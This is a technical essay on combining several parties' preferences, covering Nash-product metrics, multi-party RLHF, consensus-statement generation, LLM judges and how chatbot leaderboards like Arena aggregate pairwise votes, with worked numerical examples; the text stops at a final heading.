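The experiments used problems with two or three parties, each with two to five aims, and each algorithm ran 30 times on each problem. OptAll puts all the parties' aims into one list, regardless of who holds them. OptMPNDS and its two successors sort solutions separately for each party and look for ones that rank well with all of them. The latest, OptMPNDS3, starts its search from each party's own Pareto-optimal solutions. It comes from *Evolutionary Multiparty Distance Minimization* (2022), which also introduced map problems like those above.

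Average IGD and the new score gave different winners on 16 of 23 existing problems and the same winner on six, with one tie. On the 12 map problems in this set, OptAll always ranked first by average IGD but had the worst mean rank by the new score, 3.75 out of 4. OptMPNDS3 had the best mean rank by the new score, 1.42.

The separate losses that Zhao and colleagues give for two problems suggest that OptAll's results depend on whether the parties share Pareto-optimal solutions, rather than on OptAll serving one party at the other's expense and averaging hiding this. The parties share some Pareto-optimal solutions in the first problem but none in the second.

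| Algorithm | Shared solutions: party 1 | Party 2 | No shared solutions: party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAll | **5.75** | **5.44** | **0.0197** | **0.0071** |
| OptMPNDS2 | 15.85 | 15.85 | 0.0540 | 0.0545 |
| MOEA/D-MP | 15.96 | 15.56 | 0.0381 | 0.0351 |
| MPNNIA | 16.06 | 15.62 | 0.0396 | 0.0363 |

OptAll has the lowest loss for both parties in both problems. It would therefore rank first by the average, the minimum or the product of the unpenalised utilities, whatever the value of C, and only the penalty can lower its rank. The thresholds in these existing problems were zero, so every solution that wasn't Pareto optimal for all parties incurred a penalty, and OptAll spreads its solutions widely.

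The published scores also show that multiplying contributed little. On the map problems, they imply that C was close to 500, while average losses were mostly below 20. At those values, a unit of loss counts only about 4% more for a party that has lost 20 than for one that has lost nothing. In the problem with shared solutions, the scores imply that OptAll's penalties were about 17 units per party higher than OptMPNDS2's, which outweighed OptAll's lower IGD. An average with the same penalty would probably have produced similar rankings, but Zhao and colleagues compare their score only with an average without a penalty.

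The penalty may still be a good idea, because parties who must agree on one route have little use for a hundred routes that each suit only one of them. But they could also ignore those routes, and the score falls when a set includes them, even if the set also contains every acceptable route.

The better evidence for multiplying comes from a test that involves no algorithm. Zhao and colleagues built one set of solutions that favoured party 1 and another that lay halfway between the parties' lines, and scored both using hypervolume. The two sets had nearly identical average hypervolumes, but the balanced set did better on the product-based score whether each party had two aims or 20.

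### Four axioms for evaluation

Zhao and colleagues require four properties of a score.

- Pareto monotonicity: the score rises if one party's utility rises and nobody else's falls.
- Symmetry: exchanging the parties doesn't change the score.
- Balance preference: if two sets give the same total utility, and one can be reached from the other by narrowing the gaps between parties, the more equal set scores higher.
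- Acceptability monotonicity: replacing a mutually acceptable solution with an unacceptable one lowers the score.

The Nash product meets the first three when all utilities are positive. It meets the third because the logarithm flattens as utility grows. Zhao and colleagues compare it with several other rules, including Jain's index, which measures only how equal the utilities are and so falls when utilities of (1, 1) become (2, 1). The table adds two rules they don't consider, the sum of square roots and the harmonic mean.

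| Rule | Pareto monotonicity | Symmetry | Balance preference | Acceptability monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minimum | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jain's index | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product with penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of square roots | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmonic mean with penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

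The sum of square roots passes the same three tests as the product but can rank sets differently. Suppose one set gives the parties utilities of 1 and 10, and another gives them 4 each. The sum of square roots ranks the unequal set higher (4.16 against 4), while the product ranks the equal set higher (16 against 10). Any increasing function that flattens as utility grows would also pass these tests when summed over the parties' utilities.

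Acceptability monotonicity doesn't single out the product either, because it depends on the penalty. The harmonic mean also falls toward zero when one party's utility does, so it can meet the axiom in the same way. Zhao and colleagues say they don't claim that the axioms characterise the product uniquely.

Their proof of the fourth axiom also has a gap. It assumes a "sufficiently large" penalty rate, but the rate it needs depends on which solutions are exchanged. A solution just outside the acceptable region incurs almost no penalty because its violation is tiny. If it replaces a duplicate and fills a hole in the set's coverage, the score can rise. No fixed rate prevents every such case, so the "yes" entries in the last column hold only if the rate is chosen for a given exchange.

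### The missing condition

Of Nash's conditions, only Pareto optimality and symmetry have counterparts on this list. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is missing, but a score that depends only on the set being scored satisfies it. If C and the penalty rates are fixed, adding another algorithm to the comparison can't reverse the order of two others.

Scale invariance is a more serious omission, because it distinguishes the product from the other power means, including the sum of square roots. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives a parallel result for the sum, which is essentially the only ranking that meets the same basic conditions, such as treating parties alike, and doesn't change when each party's zero point shifts independently.

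Balance preference relies on comparing utility between parties, which Nash avoided. To say that two sets give the same total utility, one has to add the parties' utilities together, and changing one party's units changes which totals are equal. By contrast, *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) uses Nash's scale invariance to design a measure of researchers' citations.

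The new score isn't scale-invariant in practice either, because all parties share one C. Suppose set P has losses of 2 for party A and 4 for party B, set Q has losses of 3.5 and 2, and C is 5. P scores 3 × 1 = 3 and Q scores 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, so Q wins. If A reports its losses in units a tenth the size, they become 20 and 35, and C has to rise to about 36. P then wins, with 16 × 32 = 512 to Q's 1 × 34 = 34. Giving each party its own constant, scaled with that party's units, would prevent this. With constants of 50 for A and 5 for B, Q would still win, by 45 to 30.

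Zhao and colleagues come closer to Nash in a drone-routing test where the true fronts are unknown. They divide each party's hypervolume by the best that any algorithm achieved for that party, then multiply the results. Multiplying the raw hypervolumes would give the same ranking, because rescaling a party's values doesn't change how the product ranks the algorithms. Each party's zero is now its own reference point, which someone still has to choose.

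### Citing Nash for a metric

A developer who cites Nash to justify such a score needs a disagreement point for each party. If the regulator and the delivery company fail to agree, the drones presumably stay on the ground. The regulator then gets complete safety, while the company earns nothing. A shared constant taken from the worst trial run does not reflect this difference.

Nash's proof also requires a convex set of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues reply that they don't need convexity because they use the product only to compare sets that algorithms have already found. One can calculate the product without convexity, but Nash's theorem then doesn't justify choosing it over other formulas.

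If the parties' losses are already on a common scale, the developer can drop the appeal to Nash and argue directly for favouring balance. That is a reasonable aim, but the developer then has to say how much average performance to give up for a more balanced result. In this score, that trade-off depends largely on C, which Zhao and colleagues chose only to keep the utilities positive.

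## Training and writing for parties who want different things

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, because people find it easier to pick the better answer than to score each one. A statistical model turns these choices into scores, called rewards, and developers train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards. The choices don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so anyone who wants to multiply rewards has to set the zero some other way.

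### Rewards without a zero

The usual statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which leaderboards of chatbots also use. If a group's rewards for answers a and b are r(a) and r(b), the probability that a member picks a is

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to all of a group's rewards changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can reveal the right constant. Doubling the rewards does change the predictions, so the rewards have a unit, but different groups' units are comparable only under Aouad and colleagues' assumption about random errors.

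Suppose group 1 picks answer P over answer Q 73% of the time, and group 2 picks Q over P 62% of the time. The difference in reward between the two answers is then 1 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2. Both rows of the table fit these choices equally well.

| Group 1's rewards for P and Q | Group 2's rewards for P and Q | Larger sum | Larger product | Larger minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 | P (2.5 to 2) | P (1.5 to 0.75) | P (1 to 0.5) |
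| 3.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 1.5 | P (4.5 to 4) | Q (3.75 to 3.5) | Q (1.5 to 1) |

The second row adds 2 to both of group 1's rewards, which changes the winner under the product and the worst-case rule but not under the sum.

### A zero from the worst answer

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, made the Nash product their main objective for training one policy, a rule for choosing answers, on the preferences of several parties. They argue that developers should learn each party's rewards separately. In their example, half the people give answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives answer C a reward of 1 − ε. If ε is small, C is almost as good as each person's favorite. But if people always pick the answer they prefer, every pair of answers splits the population 50–50,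 and a model trained on the pooled choices can't distinguish the three.

The example depends on people choosing without error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhong and colleagues use in the rest of their analysis, C does win most of the pooled choices. With ε = 0.1, C beats A in 47.5% of the first half's choices and 71% of the second half's, or 59% overall. With two equal groups, the answer that wins most of the pooled choices always has the larger total reward, but with three or more groups it may not. The example also doesn't favour the product over the average or the worst-case rule, since all three pick C.

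For each prompt, Zhong and colleagues set a party's zero by subtracting the reward of the answer it likes least from its other rewards. This removes the arbitrary constant, but the result depends on answers that nobody would choose, as it did with the rat study in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example. Suppose the worst answer is 2 below Q for group 1 and 2 below P for group 2. Group 1 then gains 3 from P and 2 from Q, while group 2 gains 2 from P and 2.5 from Q. P wins because its product is 6 and Q's is 5. If the worst answer is 5 below Q for group 1 instead, Q wins by 12.5 to 12, although neither group has changed its mind about P or Q.

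Comparisons also provide little information about terrible answers. The estimated difference in reward is 4.6 if a group rejects an answer 99% of the time and 6.9 if it rejects the answer 99.9% of the time, but there is no finite estimate if it always rejects the answer. A chatbot can produce almost any text, so its worst possible answer is probably one that every group always rejects.

Another option Zhong and colleagues mention is to measure gains from the reward of a reference policy, such as the chatbot before the new training. Its answers are easier to compare with other answers, but like any existing model, it can preserve old advantages. A revised version of the paper multiplies the rewards themselves and treats subtracting a zero point as optional. The rewards must then be positive, so the developer has to fix the constant in some other way.

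### What the guarantees cover

The method estimates a range of plausible rewards for each party, then pessimistically chooses the policy with the largest Nash product when the rewards take their least favourable plausible values. This discourages answers that look good only because the data contain few comparisons involving them. Zhong and colleagues assume that all the parties' rewards depend on the same small set of features, so data from one party help to estimate another's rewards.

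The gap between the chosen policy's Nash product and the best possible one provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each party. The policy is also approximately Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative can raise one party's gain by more than a small percentage without lowering another's.

The error bound has the same form for the average and the worst-case rule, so the choice between them is mainly a moral one. In the 2024 version, however, the average needs less from the data because it doesn't require an estimate of each party's worst answer. That version also bounds the error in the raw product, but the product can be tiny when there are many parties. If 24 parties each gain 0.5, the product is about 0.00000006, so a guarantee that the error is below 0.001 is useless.

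The revised version includes a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. Policies trained on pooled choices stayed well short of the best possible Nash product, however many comparisons they were trained on. Learning separate rewards with shared features brought the policy closer to it, and that policy also beat the pooled one on the average reward and the lowest reward. But Zhong and colleagues didn't train a policy to maximise the average or the lowest reward, so the simulation is stronger evidence for learning separate rewards than for multiplying them.

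Some people's choices don't fit any set of rewards, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the Nash product has nothing to multiply. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues look for a lottery over answers that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other lottery, averaged over the parties. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback has a similar aim. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the method's guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to subgroups. A developer could train a separate policy for each group, but a person who belongs to two groups can receive only one policy.

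### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used the worst-case rule instead of the product. They proved a lower bound on how much a group loses when a single reward model averages everyone's preferences, compared with a model trained for that group alone. The loss grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. They call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. But when groups want incompatible things, any shared model, including one trained with the worst-case rule, must leave some group worse off than its own model would.

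The method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on the users assigned to it, and repeats. At each step of training the chatbot, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the chatbot to raise that reward. This requires comparing rewards between groups, so the lack of a fixed zero point is a problem here too.

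In a test with the small language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the worst-case method produced positive, short ones. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

For a larger model, Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results. The table shows, for one pair of groups, how often each trained model beat the original.

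| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case method | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The worst-case method seems to have used equal groups, so the second row is the fairest comparison. The method scored 8 points higher for the second group and no lower for the first. But with only 50 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points.

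*SharedRep-RLHF* later tested the method on groups of unequal size and found that it did worse for a minority as the minority's share of the data fell. The minority needed a share of about 20% to approach parity. The worst-case rule can't protect a group if the developer has too few of that group's choices to estimate its rewards. *SharedRep-RLHF* addresses this by learning traits that the groups have in common.

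Srewa and colleagues object that updating the chatbot for only the worst-served group discards what it could learn from the others. Their method gives every group some weight at each step and adjusts the weights during training. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the worst-case method as one extreme of a family of rules with an adjustable exponent, much like the power means. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) concludes that such methods make training fairer but their behaviour depends strongly on the welfare function the developer picks.

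### A lottery that no coalition can improve on

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use the Nash product to write statements for people who disagree. They prompt a language model with each person's written opinion and treat the probability that the model would then produce a statement as that person's utility for it. They choose the lottery over statements that maximizes the product of expected utilities. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, as they did for Nash's two bargainers.

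Suppose 60 people want statement A and 40 want statement B. Each person gets a utility of 1 from the preferred statement and 0 from the other. If the lottery picks A with probability p, the log of the product is

60 log p + 40 log(1 − p).

The slope of the logarithm of the Nash product is 60/p − 40/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.6. Maximizing the product therefore selects A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Maximizing the average always selects the majority's choice, A, because raising p always helps more people than it hurts.

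| Rule | Chance of A | Who could do better with a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | The 40 (0.4 instead of 0) |
| Nash product | 60% | Nobody |
| Worst-case rule | 50% | The 60 (0.6 instead of 0.5) |

The last column shows whether the lottery is in the core. *Fair mixing* (2017) explains that this test treats each of n people as owning 1/n of the decision, so a coalition of s people can choose its own lottery but carry it out only with probability s/n. The original lottery is in the core if no coalition could use its share to make at least one member better off and none worse off.

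The Nash lottery always passes. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, review the reason. Let v_i(x) be person i's expected utility from the Nash lottery x, and v_i(y) the same person's utility from any other lottery y. Moving a tiny probability t from x to y changes the sum of the logs by about

t × Σ (v_i(y)/v_i(x) − 1).

This can't be positive, because x has the largest sum, so the n ratios v_i(y)/v_i(x) add up to at most n. Suppose a coalition of s people could do better with y. For each member, (s/n) × v_i(y) would be at least v_i(x), so each ratio would be at least n/s, and at least one would be larger. The coalition's s ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

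With a coalition of one, the same result guarantees each person at least 1/n of the most they could get. This is a stronger fairness argument for the product than scale invariance, and it doesn't require anyone to have bargained. But it treats each person as a party. If an evaluator instead multiplied one score for each side, the product would be p(1 − p), which is largest at even odds.

The core also requires a zero point on the scale of values, because the proof counts the probability outside a coalition's share as worth nothing to its members. Suppose the 60 people value A at 2 and B at 1. The difference between the statements is still 1, so Bradley–Terry rewards can't distinguish this case from the original one. But the chance of A under the Nash product falls from 60% to 20%, because even B now appears to serve the majority well.

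There are other ways to define a proportional share. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a core in terms of people's shares in the decision instead of their utilities, and proves that a lottery that maximizes the product of utilities can fall outside this core. Cookson and colleagues show that the usual definition of the core no longer makes sense when the outcomes are harms, because a coalition that chooses where to put a landfill, for example, also harms people outside it.

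### From a lottery to one statement

Blair and Larson tested the theory on simulated people and 81 possible statements. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, however polarised the people were, while the statement with the highest average utility became much easier to improve on as polarisation rose. Real statements are harder to search because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with length, so Blair and Larson build them from larger chunks of text and consider only some of the combinations. The lottery is in the core only relative to the statements the search keeps, and the search may have discarded a compromise that everyone would have liked.

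Their measure of utility also works against compromises. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a statement's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose two people each have a favourite statement of ten tokens. Each token has a probability of 0.9 for the person who likes the statement and 0.5 for the other. A compromise of the same length, which both could accept, has 0.7 per token for each of them. A favourite then has a utility of 0.349 for the person who likes it and 0.001 for the other, while the compromise has 0.028 for both. A coin toss between the favourites gives each person 0.175, so the Nash lottery would use the coin toss rather than the compromise.

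Even a fair lottery produces only one statement, which the 40 people in the example may oppose. Blair and Larson therefore use the worst-case rule when a group needs a single text, arguing that everybody should find a consensus statement acceptable. They also replace probabilities with their logarithms, which add up token by token but are never positive, so they are unsuitable for multiplying. Maximising the product of the probabilities would be the same as maximising the average of their logarithms, so for a single statement the same choice could count as Nash's rule or the utilitarian one, depending on whether the probabilities or the logarithms are treated as utilities.

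They compared their search methods with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism. For each statement, they calculated a perplexity for each person, which is higher when the statement is less probable given that person's opinion, and recorded the highest value. Across three topics, their best method averaged 2.87, against 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine. But their search was designed to reduce this value, and the same language model wrote their statements and calculated the perplexities. The Habermas Machine used a different model, which may explain much of its poor result.

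No participants rated the new statements. In a separate check with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the model's probabilities correlated positively but fairly weakly with the people's own ratings. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements to help people discuss an issue, not as binding decisions.

### Judges with unstable weights

Developers often ask a language model to judge how well an answer serves several people at once. The judge has to estimate how satisfied each person would be and decide how much weight to give each one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, found that judges assign these weights inconsistently.

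Three language models scored 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, each in 55 versions that differed in wording, order or format but not in content. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance in scores between versions of the same plan was 0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight. In one case, discussing the travellers in a different order raised a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10.

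To isolate the weights, they asked Gemini 3 Flash to report a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. The weights should have been the same for every version, but they varied by about 5% with two travellers and 11% with eight. Such shifts change the weighted total only when the travellers' satisfaction scores differ. If two travellers score 9 and 3, moving from equal weights to 60–40 in favour of the first raises the total from 6 to 6.6, but if both score 6, the total stays at 6.

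The shifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores, so the satisfaction estimates were probably a bigger problem. Still, with eight travellers, using equal weights with the same satisfaction estimates reduced the variance from 0.96 to 0.72. Such variance matters in training because a small error can change which of two similar plans the method rewards.

Zheng and colleagues propose a method, DecompR, that fixes the weights before evaluating any plan and then estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately. Travellers whose requests are harder to meet get more weight. The idea comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky's comparison of what people get with the best they could have had.

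Zheng and colleagues trained a model with DecompR and tested it on 650 travel tasks. It scored 7.07 for group utility and 49.8 for fairness, compared with 6.50 and 46.4 for a model trained on a judge's overall scores. Before training, the model scored 6.17 and 48.1, so training on the overall scores made it more useful but less fair. They didn't train a model with separate estimates and equal weights, so DecompR's improvement may come from the separate estimates alone.

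DecompR adds the weighted satisfaction scores, but a developer could multiply them instead, since the separation works with any fixed rule. The weights also give travellers an incentive to present their preferences as strict requirements. In the paper's illustration, a traveller with four strict requirements gets 67% of the weight and one with none gets 9%.

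## Leaderboards built from pairwise votes

Arena (formerly LMArena) is a public leaderboard of chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one instead of scoring them. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each chatbot a single number, and ranks the chatbots by that number. It shows the numbers on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote between the two. Arena's main leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

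A single score per model would be enough if all voters had the same tastes and their votes differed only by chance. If groups of voters want different things, the score weights each group's preferences by how often that group votes.

### Rankings by age

Anyone can vote on Arena, so its voters may not be typical users. For HUMAINE, their leaderboard of 28 chatbots, Petrova and colleagues recruited people by demographic group. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Their statistical model gives each chatbot an overall skill, then adds an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. The final ranking weights these adjustments by the groups' shares of the population.

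Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores and a small difference in taste could move them several places. Gemini also came first in the older groups in both countries, so the average, the product and the worst-case rule might well produce the same winner and differ mainly in the lower ranks.

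An overall vote also shows little about particular qualities. Participants called a tie in 10% of overall verdicts but in 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety.

### Votes that cancel

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Two votes on the same pair of models cancel if they favour different models. The share of decisive votes that cancelled was 72% by one of the paper's counts and nearly two-thirds by another. The global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance of winning in only about a tenth of votes.

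Cancelled votes don't prove that groups disagree. If every group preferred the same model in each pair by 64% to 36%, 72% of the votes would still cancel. Arena also tends to pair models of similar rank, which makes close results more common. Because the data don't identify voters, Moondra and colleagues couldn't separate lasting differences between people from variation in one person's choices.

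Their evidence on language is more direct. The top five models' ranks within language families differed from their global ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, third overall, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

Ranking each language separately also spread the models' scores about a hundred times more widely. Moondra and colleagues take this as a sign that speakers of one language largely agree, but much of the extra spread is probably overfitting. They fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes and tested it on those same votes. Fifty votes are too few to rank 52 models, and if a model wins all its votes, its estimated lead has no finite value.

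*Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that Arena votes differ by language. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two language groups drawn at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. The split was usually between English and other languages.

The differences between models can be much smaller than those between groups. In May 2026, only 50 Elo points separated the top-ranked model on Arena's site from the fiftieth. Moondra and colleagues convert this gap to a 53% chance that the top model would win a vote between the two, but on the usual Elo scale the chance is 57%.

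### What a product of win rates would measure

Multiplying the groups' scores requires scores with a meaningful zero, which win rates have and Bradley–Terry scores lack. A model's win rate in a group is the share of votes it wins there, averaged over its rivals, so it is zero if the model loses every vote. The product of the win rates is the chance that people picked at random, one from each group, would all prefer the model to a rival drawn at random for each person.

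This resembles the score in Polis, except that a model's win rate depends on the other models, while agreement with a statement doesn't depend on the other statements on the list. Since one model's win is another's loss, the models' win rates in each group average 50% if every pair gets equally many votes. If every model writes poor Swahili, the win rates among Swahili speakers still average 50%, and no way of combining win rates can reveal the problem. Arena does let people vote "both bad", but Moondra and colleagues excluded those votes.

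### How an unpopular rival can reverse the order

Suppose two equally large groups compare models K, L and M. The table shows how often the first model in each pair wins.

| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| K against L | 60% | 38% |
| K against M | 60% | 95% |
| L against M | 50% | 97% |

Group 1 prefers K to L, and group 2 prefers L to K. Apart from rounding, these percentages fit a Bradley–Terry model within each group, so each group's preferences are consistent. The next table gives the win rates of K and L with and without M on the leaderboard.

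| Models on the leaderboard | Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and L | K | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.228 | 0.38 |
| K and L | L | 0.40 | 0.62 | **0.51** | **0.248** | **0.40** |
| K, L and M | K | 0.60 | 0.665 | **0.63** | **0.399** | **0.60** |
| K, L and M | L | 0.45 | 0.795 | 0.62 | 0.358 | 0.45 |

Adding M changes the winner from L to K under all three rules, although M's own product is only 0.018 and nobody has changed their mind about K or L. In group 1, M is competitive, and K does 10 points better against it than L does. In group 2, K and L both beat M almost every time, so the votes on M hardly distinguish them. Adding M therefore gives group 1's preference more weight.

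Nash's independence condition can't prevent this because it applies only when removing some outcomes leaves the others unchanged. Here, adding M changes K's outcome from (0.60, 0.38) to (0.60, 0.665) before any scores are multiplied or added. The product satisfies independence for any fixed set of scores, but these scores depend on which entries are on the list.

A single Bradley–Terry ranking of all the votes has the same weakness. Fleisig and colleagues explain that it amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the others. If every pair received the same number of votes, the ranking would therefore reverse K and L, just as the average does.

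They looked for this effect in about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Including or excluding one developer's family of models moved others by one to four places. Some of that movement was noise, since removing the same number of random votes also moved models, but several families had larger effects than random removal could produce. More votes would reduce the noise but not the effect of the rivals, since that effect appears in the example even with exact percentages. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) likewise found that removing influential models could reorder many others, so retiring an old model can change the ranking of current ones.

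HUMAINE largely avoids the reversal. A model's score is its expected number of points from playing each of the other 27 models once, so adding a model changes everyone's score. But Petrova and colleagues average the groups' skills before calculating those points. Once the skills are estimated, other models don't affect which of two models ranks higher. In the example, averaging the groups' Bradley–Terry scores puts L ahead with or without M, because group 2's preference is slightly stronger. Multiplying separate HUMAINE scores for each group would bring the problem back.

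### Using one opponent for every model

An evaluator could instead compare every model with the same reference model. Adding a model then doesn't change the other models' scores, but the choice of reference can determine which model wins. Suppose the reference is either M or another model, R, which is as good as K for group 2 but poor for group 1.

| Reference | K's win rates | L's win rates | Larger product |
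|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.60 and 0.95 | 0.50 and 0.97 | K (0.570 to 0.485) |
| R | 0.95 and 0.50 | 0.93 and 0.62 | L (0.577 to 0.475) |

The average and the worst-case rule pick the same winners. A fixed reference therefore makes the results depend on one model instead of the whole list, much as a disagreement point does.

It also makes some comparisons less informative. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts, with language models as judges. They compared each ranking with one based on all pairs of models. With one judge, the rank correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 depending on the reference, where 1 means the same order. The strongest model, o3, was the worst reference because it beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about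 how the others compared. References from the middle of the ranking generally worked best.

A reference that is average overall may still be very weak or strong for one group, as M is for group 2. Sample size is also a problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55–45 advantage between two models takes about 1,000 prompts with the most informative reference and 1,372 with o3. An evaluator who wants that precision for every group would need roughly that many prompts per group.

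### Room for a large minority

Some researchers have stopped looking for a better single score. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show that pairwise votes can hide whether a minority likes any of the top-ranked models. In one electorate, 60% of people rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In another, opinions are more mixed, and each person's favourite is a, b or c. Both electorates produce the same percentages for every pair, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks a, b and c on top in both, even though 40% of the first electorate consider them the three worst models.

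Their remedy is local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first electorate, the top three of a, b and c is unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. The same list is stable in the second electorate. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, its top k models form a locally stable list.

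As with the core, a group's claim depends on its size, but the test doesn't add or multiply anyone's scores, so it needs no zero point or unit. A newcomer like M can't make a stable list unstable unless many people prefer it to everything already on the list. Small groups get little protection, though. A list of the top 30 models could satisfy the condition even if a group with 3% of the users found all of them useless.

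Haghtalab and colleagues' method picks models in rounds, each time focusing on users whom the earlier picks served poorly. They prove that, for any omitted model, the share of users who prefer it to every model in the top k is at most a constant divided by k. For rankings, the constant is about 64 with the best setting, so for lists of about 64 models or fewer, the bound is 100% or more and guarantees nothing.

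The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues built an artificial population from Arena's rankings of 20 models in 20 categories of prompt. When people within a category had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and the top five, while the method's rankings were stable at every length. The researchers couldn't run the method on Arena's existing votes because it has to choose which pairs each person sees and needs more comparisons per person as the list grows.

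### Choosing a model by lottery

A maximal lottery over models works like Zhong and colleagues' lottery over answers. A model drawn from it wins, on average, at least half its votes against any rival. In the example with K, L and M, the lottery always picks L, whether or not M is included, because L beats K in 51% of the combined votes and M in 73.5%.

The maximal lottery can neglect a group because it uses combined votes, so Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries. The strictest form is a worst-case rule that maximises the lottery's lowest win rate over all groups and all rivals. It would choose L with probability 6/11 and K with probability 5/11. This gives a lowest win rate of about 45%, compared with 40% for L alone and 38% for K alone.

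M doesn't affect this lottery either. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding a new model can't change the probabilities of unrelated models if some existing model does at least as well as the new one against every opponent in every group. M meets this condition because it never does better than L. This guarantee is weaker than Nash's independence condition but more useful here, because it stops developers from helping a model by adding many inferior versions to the leaderboard.

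On Arena votes split into four language groups, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and its lowest win rate in any group was higher. On HUMAINE votes split by ethnicity, making the lottery more robust raised the win rates in the groups where they had been lowest and slightly lowered them where they had been highest. Khalaf and colleagues measured these win rates on votes they hadn't used to choose the lottery, so overfitting is less of a concern than in the rankings by language.

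A company could use such a lottery to assign a model to each request. But a person in group 1 would still get L more than half the time. If the company knows which group a user belongs to, or can let users choose, it can offer both models and doesn't need the lottery.

### Small portfolios

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a few rankings instead of one. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability, and a portfolio of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them does. At the same threshold, five rankings covered over 96% of Arena votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

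This test is generous because the portfolio counts as a success if any of its rankings fits. Any ranking and its reverse would together cover every vote at a threshold of 50%, even if people had voted at random. The result therefore doesn't establish that users fall into five groups with different tastes.

A portfolio of models is more useful to a buyer. Moondra and colleagues count a vote as covered if they estimate that some model in the portfolio has at least an 80% chance of matching or beating the vote's winner. Six models chosen by one of their methods covered 39% of votes, while the top six in the global ranking covered 21%. The top six included three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they probably appealed to many of the same people. But each vote compares only two models, so the estimates for the other 50 depend on the fitted rankings.

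### When one number is still needed

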